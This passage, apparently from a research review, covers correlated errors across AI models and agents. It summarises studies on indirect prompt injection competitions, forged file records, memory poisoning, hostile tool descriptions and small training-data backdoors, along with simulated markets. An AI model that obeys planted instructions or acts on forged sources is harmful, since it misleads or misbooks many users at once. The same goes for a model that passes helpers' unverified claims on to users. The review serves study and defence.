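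Spiro defines a forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error on an event includes the same outcome. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them each answer 50% plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though they share no beliefs or methods. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from another study that may not have measured errors in the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlation.

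### Questions that defeat every model

Groups of models with the same pairwise correlation can still differ in how often all their members fail at once, as the populations of a million agents did. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured such joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the shared errors of every pair predicted 2.3%. This suggests that some failures have a cause that affects all the models at once, and that pairwise figures underestimate how often such failures occur.

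With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. But on coding tasks, which Chen checked by running the programs, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

The format of a test also affects how often models are found to make the same mistake. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. Multiple-choice versions hide many of these shared failures, because in a large pool some model will usually guess the right option. Questions without options are closer to the work of a personal agent, which has no list of answers to choose from when it rebooks a flight.

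### The objection that some questions are simply hard

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that findings of excess agreement depend on how an analyst defines independence. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-authored the hiring theorem.

In the example of models A and B, the correlation of 0.375 could come entirely from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions are so easy that neither model misses them. The other 400 are hard, and each model misses half of them, independently of the other. Both then miss a quarter of the hard questions, which is 100, so the table of right and wrong answers and the correlation are the same as before. Similarly, two models may choose the same wrong option because it would tempt anyone.

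Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d sets how easy the item is, and a sets how strongly ability affects the result. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong options. Jo and colleagues then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and measured the correlation between models in the differences. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

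This could mean that the models are largely independent once difficulty is taken into account. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the questions affected by it will look hard, and the baseline will count the shared mistakes as an effect of difficulty.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, and the excess correlation almost vanished, although those models probably share training data and basic design. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that had seemed hard when only OpenAI's models were tested. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction model, trained to predict people's incomes. Testing only similar models can therefore hide a monoculture. Jo and colleagues also prove that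 a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared errors.

Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. HELM's models vary mainly along a single scale of ability, so the data can't show whether their errors are independent or the set of models is too uniform to test. The Hugging Face models form two clusters that match their makers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. They advise researchers to justify their choice of models and baseline, try several reasonable baselines and investigate any differences.

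Kohli's results seem to contradict the first experiment. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than Kohli's panel. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' errors. A question that is easy for people and hard for every model counts as difficult only by the second method. Both results could be right if models share many mistakes that people don't make.

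### When a different model would help

If a million agents misread the same alert, the airline faces a million mistaken rebookings whatever the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because switching models removes only the correlation that comes from the model. Switching would do little against a forged notice that every model accepts. Giving agents a way to verify the airport's notices would help more in that case.

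Several studies have compared error correlations within and across model families:

| Study and comparison | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model against different models | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models on a mix of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models on a harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Kohli and Chen compared related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that switching to a different family made little difference to how correlated the errors were. Begin and colleagues found a much larger drop in correlation because they started with identical copies. Their comparison is closer to how personal agents are used, since users of one product often run the same model. Even so, if a correlation of 0.40 remained between every pair of agents, the effective number of independent agents could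 never exceed 2.5.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint failures either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ both fail as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For models A and B, this gives 4% + 6% = 10%. Replacing B with a model that errs 30% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.2 with A gives 6% + 3.7% = 9.7%, so the extra errors cancel almost all of the benefit of the lower correlation.

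Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. They judged whether claims were true using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

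Company names do not reliably predict which models will differ. Claude and Gemini had the highest error correlation of any pair on Kohli's panel, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses strayed on 62 tasks and reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Differences in model versions and tasks may explain the contrast between the two Claude–Gemini results. If so, a low correlation on one task may not hold for another.

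It may be better to choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models from 20 providers answered 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart, which indicates shared patterns in the text. Models with fewer shared patterns also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou suspect current models have little diversity to exploit.

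### Shared failures in agent tasks

Coding agents provide some of the best data on tasks that require action. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and an agent solves a problem if its code changes pass the tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the ten best agents on the public leaderboard all solved the same 285 problems and all failed on the same 51. The ten solved 77% of the problems on average. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have solved only about 38 of the same problems, and there would almost certainly have been no problem that all ten failed to solve.

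Problem difficulty explains part of this overlap. Before any of these agents existed, human programmers had estimated how long each problem would take. None of the 285 shared successes had an estimate above four hours, while a third of the 51 shared failures had one above an hour. But 14% of the shared failures had estimates under 15 minutes, so these estimates don't fully predict which problems agents fail. Some of the ten agents may also run on the same model. Fewer than half of the leaderboard's entries clearly identify a single model.

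The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, also has a large effect on how many problems it solves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 problems, depending on the scaffold. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compared two agents that used the same model in different scaffolds. Both solved the same 205 problems, one solved another 60, the other solved a different 40, and both failed on the remaining 195, so most of each agent's failures were shared. These counts give an error correlation of 0.60, close to the figure for copies of one model in the betting experiment.

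Two agents can also fail the same task for different reasons. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorts agents' failures by the specific error involved. In one comparison, 264 failures classed as "incomplete work" fell into 163 more specific groups. Some specific errors persisted when the researchers changed the model version or the harness. These include errors made by Claude Sonnet 5, so persistent errors aren't confined to old models.

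Different models also often behave alike when they succeed. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as software for handling files or email. On 58% of the tasks, successful runs by different models used largely the same tools. This is probably because some tools are right for the task, but a fault in a popular tool could still stop agents built on quite different models.

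### What test questions leave out

A benchmark gives every model the same prompt, whereas a personal agent also receives its user's instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy. Differences between users might have a similar effect. But the researchers deliberately chose different roles, and many users may never change their agent's default settings.

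Memory could lower or raise the correlation between agents' errors. One user's agent may have a note from last year that strikes at an airport usually end early, which would make it less likely to rebook than agents without that note. But agents that read a forged page on Monday may save its claim and act on it on Thursday, after the page is gone. Most benchmark questions stand alone, so an error on one can't carry over to the next.

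Most of these tests also leave out tools and shared sources. A multiple-choice question contains nearly everything the model will see, while an agent has to find its evidence. Two models with independent errors on a test could both fail if the same search index returned the same forged alert to each. Agents' errors could therefore be more correlated in use than on benchmarks.

These measurements also average over questions chosen for other purposes. Accidents might resemble a random sample of such questions, but an attacker can test many versions of a page on the main models and publish the one that fools them all. That attacker would find the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong more useful than the average correlation of 0.39.

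## Experiments in which agents read poisoned sources

Researchers test how easily a bad source can mislead an agent by planting false or hostile content where the agent will read it and counting how often the agent fails.

Such a test measures susceptibility, the share of agents that fail when they meet the content. The damage to a population also depends on reach, the share of agents that meet it at all:

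Failures = number of agents × reach × susceptibility

Suppose 2% of 10 million personal agents read a forged travel alert, and 5% of those 200,000 agents act on it. Then 10,000 travellers end up with a wrong booking. Halving the reach would help as much as halving the susceptibility, but few experiments measure reach. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that the attack experiments it examined mostly involved single agents.

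Both reach and the length of a fault depend on where the attacker plants the content.

| Where the content is | Agents that one item can reach | How long the fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A web page read live | Those that open the page while the content is there | Until someone corrects the page |
| A shared search index | Those whose searches return the document, in any product that uses the index | Until the index drops or refreshes its copy |
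| Long-term memory | Those that read the source and saved its claim | Until the user or the software deletes the memory, even if the page is long gone |
| A tool's description | Those connected to the tool | Until the tool's maker corrects the text or the user disconnects the tool |
| Training data | All those that run on the model | Until the provider retrains or replaces the model |

Poisoned content needs to work on only one model to threaten a single product, but it has to work on models from different companies to threaten several products at once.

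### Hostile instructions on live pages

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that the models read while doing 41 invented tasks. In most tasks, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

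The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. So a page that can fool the most robust model is the most likely to cause a common-mode failure across companies.

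Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these transfer rates. They also saw the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, which few real attackers would. But human testers may miss attacks that a machine would find. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same test environment. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

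Newer models resist such attacks better. For its Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested models against 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's Muse, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra, which powered Dots at their launch, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two scores differ because the tests used different sets of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the figures for Opus 5 and Muse Spark.

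Moving a population of agents to a new model can simultaneously change how susceptible they all are to poisoned sources. OpenAI gave its models access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in everyday use.

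Safeguards outside the model can help too. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers got ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded at least once in 81 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. When Anthropic added one filter for incoming content and another for outgoing actions, attackers succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. But all of a product's agents rely on the same filters, so a way around them would work on every agent.

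### What a 1% success rate means for a population

A 1% attack success rate may be safe for one user but still cause many failures across millions of users. If each agent meets one hostile page a year, a single user can expect to wait about a century for a failure, but 10 million users would have about 100,000 failures a year between them.

The rate also conceals whether the failures come together. In a competition, it is the share of attempts that succeed, and the attempts use many different texts. Suppose 200,000 agents read each hostile page. A 1% rate could then mean either of these:

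- Every page fools a random 1% of its readers, so each page causes about 2,000 failures.
- One page in 100 fools all its readers and the other 99 fool nobody, so most pages do nothing but one causes 200,000 failures.

The average is 2,000 failures per page in both cases. But if a few pages fool every agent, an attacker can test drafts in private and publish only one that works. The 1% failure rate then indicates how hard such a page is to write, and is almost no use for predicting how many agents it will fool.

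The competition's results suggest that successful texts are rare but fairly reliable. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If half of the 200,000 readers failed, one page would cause 100,000 failures. The true number would probably be lower, because the reruns repeated the same task and conversation, while real users give their agents different instructions.

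### Ordinary-looking content in search results

Planted text can influence agents even if it contains no instructions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports on questions such as which antivirus software to buy. The agents kept returning to the same pages on sites that anyone can edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding as few as 13 words to one of these pages could get the planted text retrieved in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cited in 38% to 51% of reports.

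This is one of the few experiments that measure something close to reach. Suppose 1% of 10 million personal agents research antivirus software in a given month, and they search in the same way. Of those 100,000 agents, 57,000 to 76,000 would retrieve the planted text, which is less than 1% of the whole population, and 38,000 to 51,000 would cite it. A personal agent may be able to buy a product as well as cite it, though citing it doesn't mean the agent will buy it.

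Excluding pages written by users stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for unusual content didn't reliably find the planted text.

False content doesn't always spread further when agents have more items in common. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a film recommender with 100 user agents and a separate agent for each film. When they cut the catalogue from 200 films to 50, so that users had more films in common, false content spread further among the film agents, but its spread among the user agents followed no clear pattern.

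In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) ran the experiment closest to the forged travel alert. They asked coding agents questions about 180 fictional facts and put the answers in a folder of files. They then added a forged correction and left the genuine record in the folder. A careful reader could spot two flaws in the forgery. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

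Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, accepted the false claim for 31 of the 180 facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, accepted it for 172. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws, the numbers rose to 175 for Claude Opus 5 and 180 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One convincing forgery worked on leading models from two companies. An explicit instruction to automated readers failed in every setting tested, and a filter that looks for such instructions would not catch a plain false notice. The facts were fictional, though, so the models had no background knowledge to check the forgery against. An agent planning a trip to Lisbon could also look for news of the strike elsewhere.

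### Errors that pass through a summary

To save money, an agent product may use a cheaper model to read the sources and give the main model only a summary. Wang and Mannby found that this can undo the main model's caution. When Opus 5 itself read a folder containing several flawed forgeries, it made one error in 180. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read the folder and reported back, Opus 5 made 75. Opus 5 had noticed the forgery's missing record of origin every time it opened the file, but Haiku mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 summaries.

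In another experiment by Wang and Mannby, an attacking agent misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to a summarising agent that saw neither the attack nor the source. They tested five summarising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models made no errors in 780 runs with an honest worker, but gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases with a corrupted one, depending on the model. When the summarisers also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 runs, even though the workers were still misled.

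The high error rate isn't very surprising, since the summarising agents had no other evidence. But it means a strong model at the end of the chain adds little protection unless it can read what the worker read. Anthropic's system card mentions internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on its helper agents' claims to users without verifying them.

Checking the source works only if the source is sound. Rereading the airport's notice corrects a worker's misreading, but if somebody has forged the notice, every agent that checks it gets the same false confirmation. The clean forgeries fooled Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when the models read the files directly.

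A general warning may also help. In a smaller test with one of the coding products, Wang and Mannby told a checking agent only that the files might be unreliable, and errors fell from 15 in 40 to one in 40. Requiring the helper to quote the original record reduced errors to three in 40, but the difference between the two results is too small to show which method is better.

The form of a false claim also affects which models accept it. In a simulation with 18 models, forged evidence overturned correct answers 91% to 100% of the time for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% of the time for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A bare assertion from another agent changed the four large models' answers at most 1% of the time and Llama's 51% of the time. A forged document could thus be a common-mode threat to the leading products even if a bare assertion passed between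 agents is not.

### False facts saved in memory

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a planted claim does harm only if an agent saves it to memory, retrieves it during a later task and then acts on it. If 90% of the agents that read a page save its claim, half of those retrieve it and half of those that retrieve it act on it, then 22.5% of the agents that read the page act on the claim.

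*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested the first stage, planting a memory, on assistants that people already use. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT-5.4, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The method therefore works on assistants from different companies, but a single page would be a common-mode threat only if the same wording worked on all three.

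Success in the later stages depends heavily on the task. When the new request was closely related to the planted memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of the model's responses and in 3.0% to 66.0% of tests of its actions, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the rate never exceeded 5%. These results are more useful than some higher rates reported earlier. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an attack with a reported success rate above 70% on most datasets had been tested mainly under idealised conditions.

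TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The scenario shows why memory matters for joint failures. Agents could pick up the false claim over several months without any visible effect, and a storm that cancels thousands of flights could then lead them all to recommend the company on the same afternoon.

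*MemoryDojo* (2026) runs each agent through a series of tasks, carries its memory from one to the next, and checks whether content planted in one session leads to harm in a later one. A test that ends when the agent closes the page would miss this delayed harm.

### Hostile text in a tool's description

An agent's software gives the model a short description of what each connected tool does and when to use it. These descriptions are part of the model's input even if it never calls the tools. A hostile line in the description of a popular shopping connector could therefore reach the agent of everyone who has connected it, whenever the software loads that description.

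The competition offers some related evidence, although participants planted their attacks in the data that tools returned, not in the tool descriptions. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in these tool-use tasks, 3.13% when agents operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% in coding tasks. A poisoned description could do more damage than one bad result because it stays in place from task to task. Agents from several companies may also read the same description, but whether they all fail would depend on how each company's model responds to the wording.

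### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also publish documents in the hope that AI companies will collect them to train a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison a model at every size tested, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

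After training on the documents, the models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. An agent running on such a model would work normally until it read the phrase, so ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. An attacker could put the phrase on a popular page and disable every agent that runs on the model and reads the page.

The experiment doesn't show that poisoned documents could make a personal agent book the wrong flight. The models were small by current standards, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and companies filter their data and train models further before release. The experiment also didn't test whether the same documents would affect different companies' models. But AI companies collect much of their text from the same public web, so the same 250 documents could end up in several companies' training data.

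## Simulated populations of agents acting on the same information

In a market, unlike in most of the attack experiments, one agent's mistake affects the others, because every purchase or sale moves the price they see. Researchers study such effects by putting many agents into a simulated market or shop, giving them the same information and recording the combined result. Most of this work concerns trading, where researchers can set an asset's true value and measure how far the price deviates from it.

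### How alike different models trade

Ross and colleagues, who derived the risk floor for trading agents, gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its responses.

For each model, they then fitted a line that predicted its orders from the price gap alone. The line captures the sensible tendency to buy more of an asset that is $20 too cheap than of one that is $10 too cheap. It doesn't capture the rest of the order, such as extra buying because analysts are optimistic. If these remainders rise and fall together in two models, the models have something in common besides a response to the price gap.

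Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The average score and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs. Only the average score was a significant predictor. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

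The evidence for this is thin. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one weak and erratic model would lower both the capability and the correlation of six pairs, and could produce much of the trend by itself. The models came from four providers, with at most two from each, so at most three pairs shared a provider, which is too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. The panel also didn't pair any model with a copy of itself, although two people who use the same personal agent are often running the same model.

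A correlated remainder may not be a mistake, either. Two good human analysts who read the same encouraging report might both buy, and capable models may use such information more consistently than weak ones. The trend with capability is still believable, mainly because Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models' test answers.

### One market with accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues also built a market with a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each round, the AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value, then chose how much to buy or sell. They shared the market with "noise traders", which placed random orders. The price rose when purchases exceeded sales and fell when sales exceeded purchases.

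All the AI traders in a market ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With each model, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. In markets with only AI traders, the remaining gap was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet had the highest benchmark scores of the three but left the largest gap, because it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing.

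Agreement between agents was useful here because they all had a roughly correct estimate, so their trades pushed the price in the right direction. They had less reason to trade as the price approached that estimate.

In the next test, every AI trader also read eight market comments each round. When the comments mixed vague good and bad news, AI traders still priced the asset better than random traders. The researchers then replaced these comments with eight that claimed the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100, a trader should buy. But an agent that believes the comments cuts the $120 estimate to between about $92 and $96, decides that $100 is too expensive, and sells.

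With only AI traders in the market, the false comments made the average pricing error five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value under the mixed comments, but under the false ones only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Random traders' mistakes largely cancel out, but the AI traders were all reading the same comments, so each additional AI trader made the error worse.

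That mechanism would probably operate in other markets, but the factor of five to seven applies only to this one. Ross and colleagues ran each condition three times, with one asset and fairly small models. Every agent read the false comments in every round. The comments also told agents what to do, so the test partly measured obedience. Newer models are better at ignoring instructions in what they read, though Wang and Mannby's forged records fooled leading models without giving any instructions.

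The researchers also never put two different AI models in the same market, so the market tests can't show whether a mixture would have done better. They didn't vary the number of agents either, so the tests can't show whether the risk floor their formula predicts appears in a market.

### Crowding and automatic selling

Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, simulated AI agents that manage investments for many clients. The simulation has 20 large US stocks, with returns sampled from actual daily data for 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Each one does the following:

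1. It forms a view of each stock, with the same mix of common, provider and client influences as in Kohli's formula.
2. When the client consults it, which happens more often after large market moves, it shifts money towards the stocks it favours.
3. Every day, it runs an automatic risk check. Half of the agents sell if the market becomes too volatile for their client, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.
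4. It trades immediately, and the combined orders of all agents move prices.

Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents themselves caused a market-wide fall over five days of 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. But the market's ordinary volatility barely changed, rising from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would have missed the risk.

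Kohli compared populations ranging from fully independent views to a single provider, and these falls changed little or became slightly smaller as the agents' views became more alike. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to pay for it. If a million agents share that preference, the first stock becomes too expensive and the second too cheap, but little money leaves the market as a whole.

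The risk checks have a different effect because they move money from stocks into cash. All the agents estimate volatility the same way from the same prices, so many of them sell on the same day. Their selling lowers prices and raises volatility, which can cause further sales. This is a synchronised response, since the figures are accurate and each sale protects a client.

Kohli tested how much the agents' speed matters by giving the same views to a traditional automated adviser that reviews each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The fast agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. The exact ratio is uncertain because the comparison used only three runs per setting. When agents managed 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79.

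Kohli concludes that shared models cause crowding in individual stocks while synchronised automation causes market-wide falls. The simulation supports the second claim better than the first, because crowding depended much more on how boldly agents acted on their views than on how many providers supplied those views. When agents acted more boldly, price distortions between stocks rose from 3.3% to about 4.5%, and market-wide falls hardly changed. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the distortions between stocks by only 1% to 5%.

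The result depends on the assumed shares of agents with each type of risk check. If few real agents sold automatically, automatic selling would contribute much less to market-wide falls. The model also represents all other investors by a formula for how prices respond to orders, so none of them can decide to buy after a fall. Kohli acknowledges that other investors could reduce the falls, or worsen them by selling ahead of the agents.

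### A false report that reaches one provider or all of them

Kohli then made some agents too pessimistic about the market for five days, as a poisoned news source or a compromised provider might. Kohli paired each run with an otherwise identical one without the false report, so the difference in prices shows how far the report lowered them.

| Agents that receive the false report | Share of all agents | Largest fall it causes |
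|---|---|---|
| Those of one provider among ten equal ones | 10% | 0.19% |
| Those of the largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| Those of the largest consumer provider | 80% | 1.05% |
| Those of every provider | 100% | 1.22% |

When the report reached every provider's agents, diversity among providers did not reduce the fall, which was 1.22% with today's concentrated consumer market and 1.28% with ten equal providers. When it reached only one provider's agents, the damage depended heavily on that provider's size. Kohli calculates that compromising the dominant consumer provider does about 5.7 times as much damage as compromising one of ten equal providers, and nearly as much as compromising every provider.

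The dominant provider has eight times as many agents as one of ten equal providers, but the fall in prices was less than eight times as large. In Kohli's model, each additional order moves the price by less than the one before. Many other harms would not taper off like this. If a compromised provider's agents each rebooked a traveller by mistake, eight times as many agents would book eight times as many wrong tickets.

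This test shows what a false belief does once agents hold it, but not how likely they are to accept it, because Kohli wrote the belief directly into them. Ross and colleagues used real models that could have rejected the false comments, but showed the comments to every agent. Neither simulation therefore estimates both how many agents would see false information and how likely they would be to accept it.

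### A replay of the 2020 crash

Kohli replayed the actual daily returns from seven periods of market stress and added the agents' trades. In 2020, an index of the 20 stocks fell 39.7% from its peak. The simulated fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper with agents managing 10% of the market, and 6.1 points deeper with agents managing 5%.

The effect differed in other crises. Agents with 10% of the market deepened the 1998 fall by 2.5 points and the 2011 fall by 1.8, but they reduced the 2008 fall by 1.5 points because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. Automatic selling was most harmful in fast crashes, when agents had little time to reverse their trades.

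The replay shows how Kohli's rules interact with a real sequence of returns, but it is too simplified to forecast the next crash. Some funds sold automatically when volatility rose in 2020, so the historical returns already reflect some selling of this kind. The simulation adds the agents' sales to it without allowing anyone else to change their behaviour. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

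### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Experiments on herding seem at first to contradict these warnings. Herding is a form of cascade in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, compared AI models with 32 finance professionals from an earlier laboratory study in London. Hansen and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but give only their own views.

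The game has one asset, worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing this signal, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one is using the signal, while one who would buy after either is ignoring it. A trader who ignores the signal and buys is herding if most earlier traders also bought.

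Hansen and Lee used four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In one version of the game, ignoring the signal is never profitable. The AI agents fully followed their signals in 61% of decisions in that version, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price adjusts slowly to trades, so copying others is sometimes profitable. The table shows the results for this second version. Its final column covers agents that the researchers told when copying would be profitable.

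| Decision | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Copy the majority | About 6% | 0% | 47% |

Without the extra guidance, the AI agents never copied the majority, though doing so would have been profitable in 37% of cases. Their written reasoning suggests that they often overlooked the other traders. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a bad signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so its expected value was 30 and selling was right. But the earlier purchases were also evidence, and including them put the expected value at 83 even after a bad signal, so the agent should have bought.

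Low herding would limit cascades, but it gives no protection against a common-mode failure. In the game, each signal is right or wrong independently of the others, so most traders have good information. If a million agents read the same forged travel alert, they all have the same wrong signal, and a population in which 97% follow their signals does worse than one in which only half do. Hansen and Lee say they don't study model monoculture, but they note that people who use AI to interpret information may end up with more similar signals.

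Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, models analysts who make recommendations one after another. In the model, cascades of identical actions become more likely when many of the analysts rely on the same AI signal.

Hansen and Lee used the behaviour they had recorded to simulate 1,000 longer markets. When agents had been told when copying was profitable, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value in at least three-quarters of markets. But a few markets started with misleading signals that later traders copied, and in the worst case the price was wrong by almost 100, the largest possible error. The average error stayed well above zero even though the typical market improved.

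A small change in wording caused the clearest shared failure. When the researchers replaced the original white and blue signals with green for good news and red for bad, the agents still followed their signals in over 98% of decisions. When the researchers reversed the new colours, the share fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, so every agent would have failed in a population that ran entirely on that model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before, and Amazon's Nova Pro remained mostly rational.

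These models are several generations old, and newer ones may handle both the trading history and the colours better. Nagaraj and Lee point out that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

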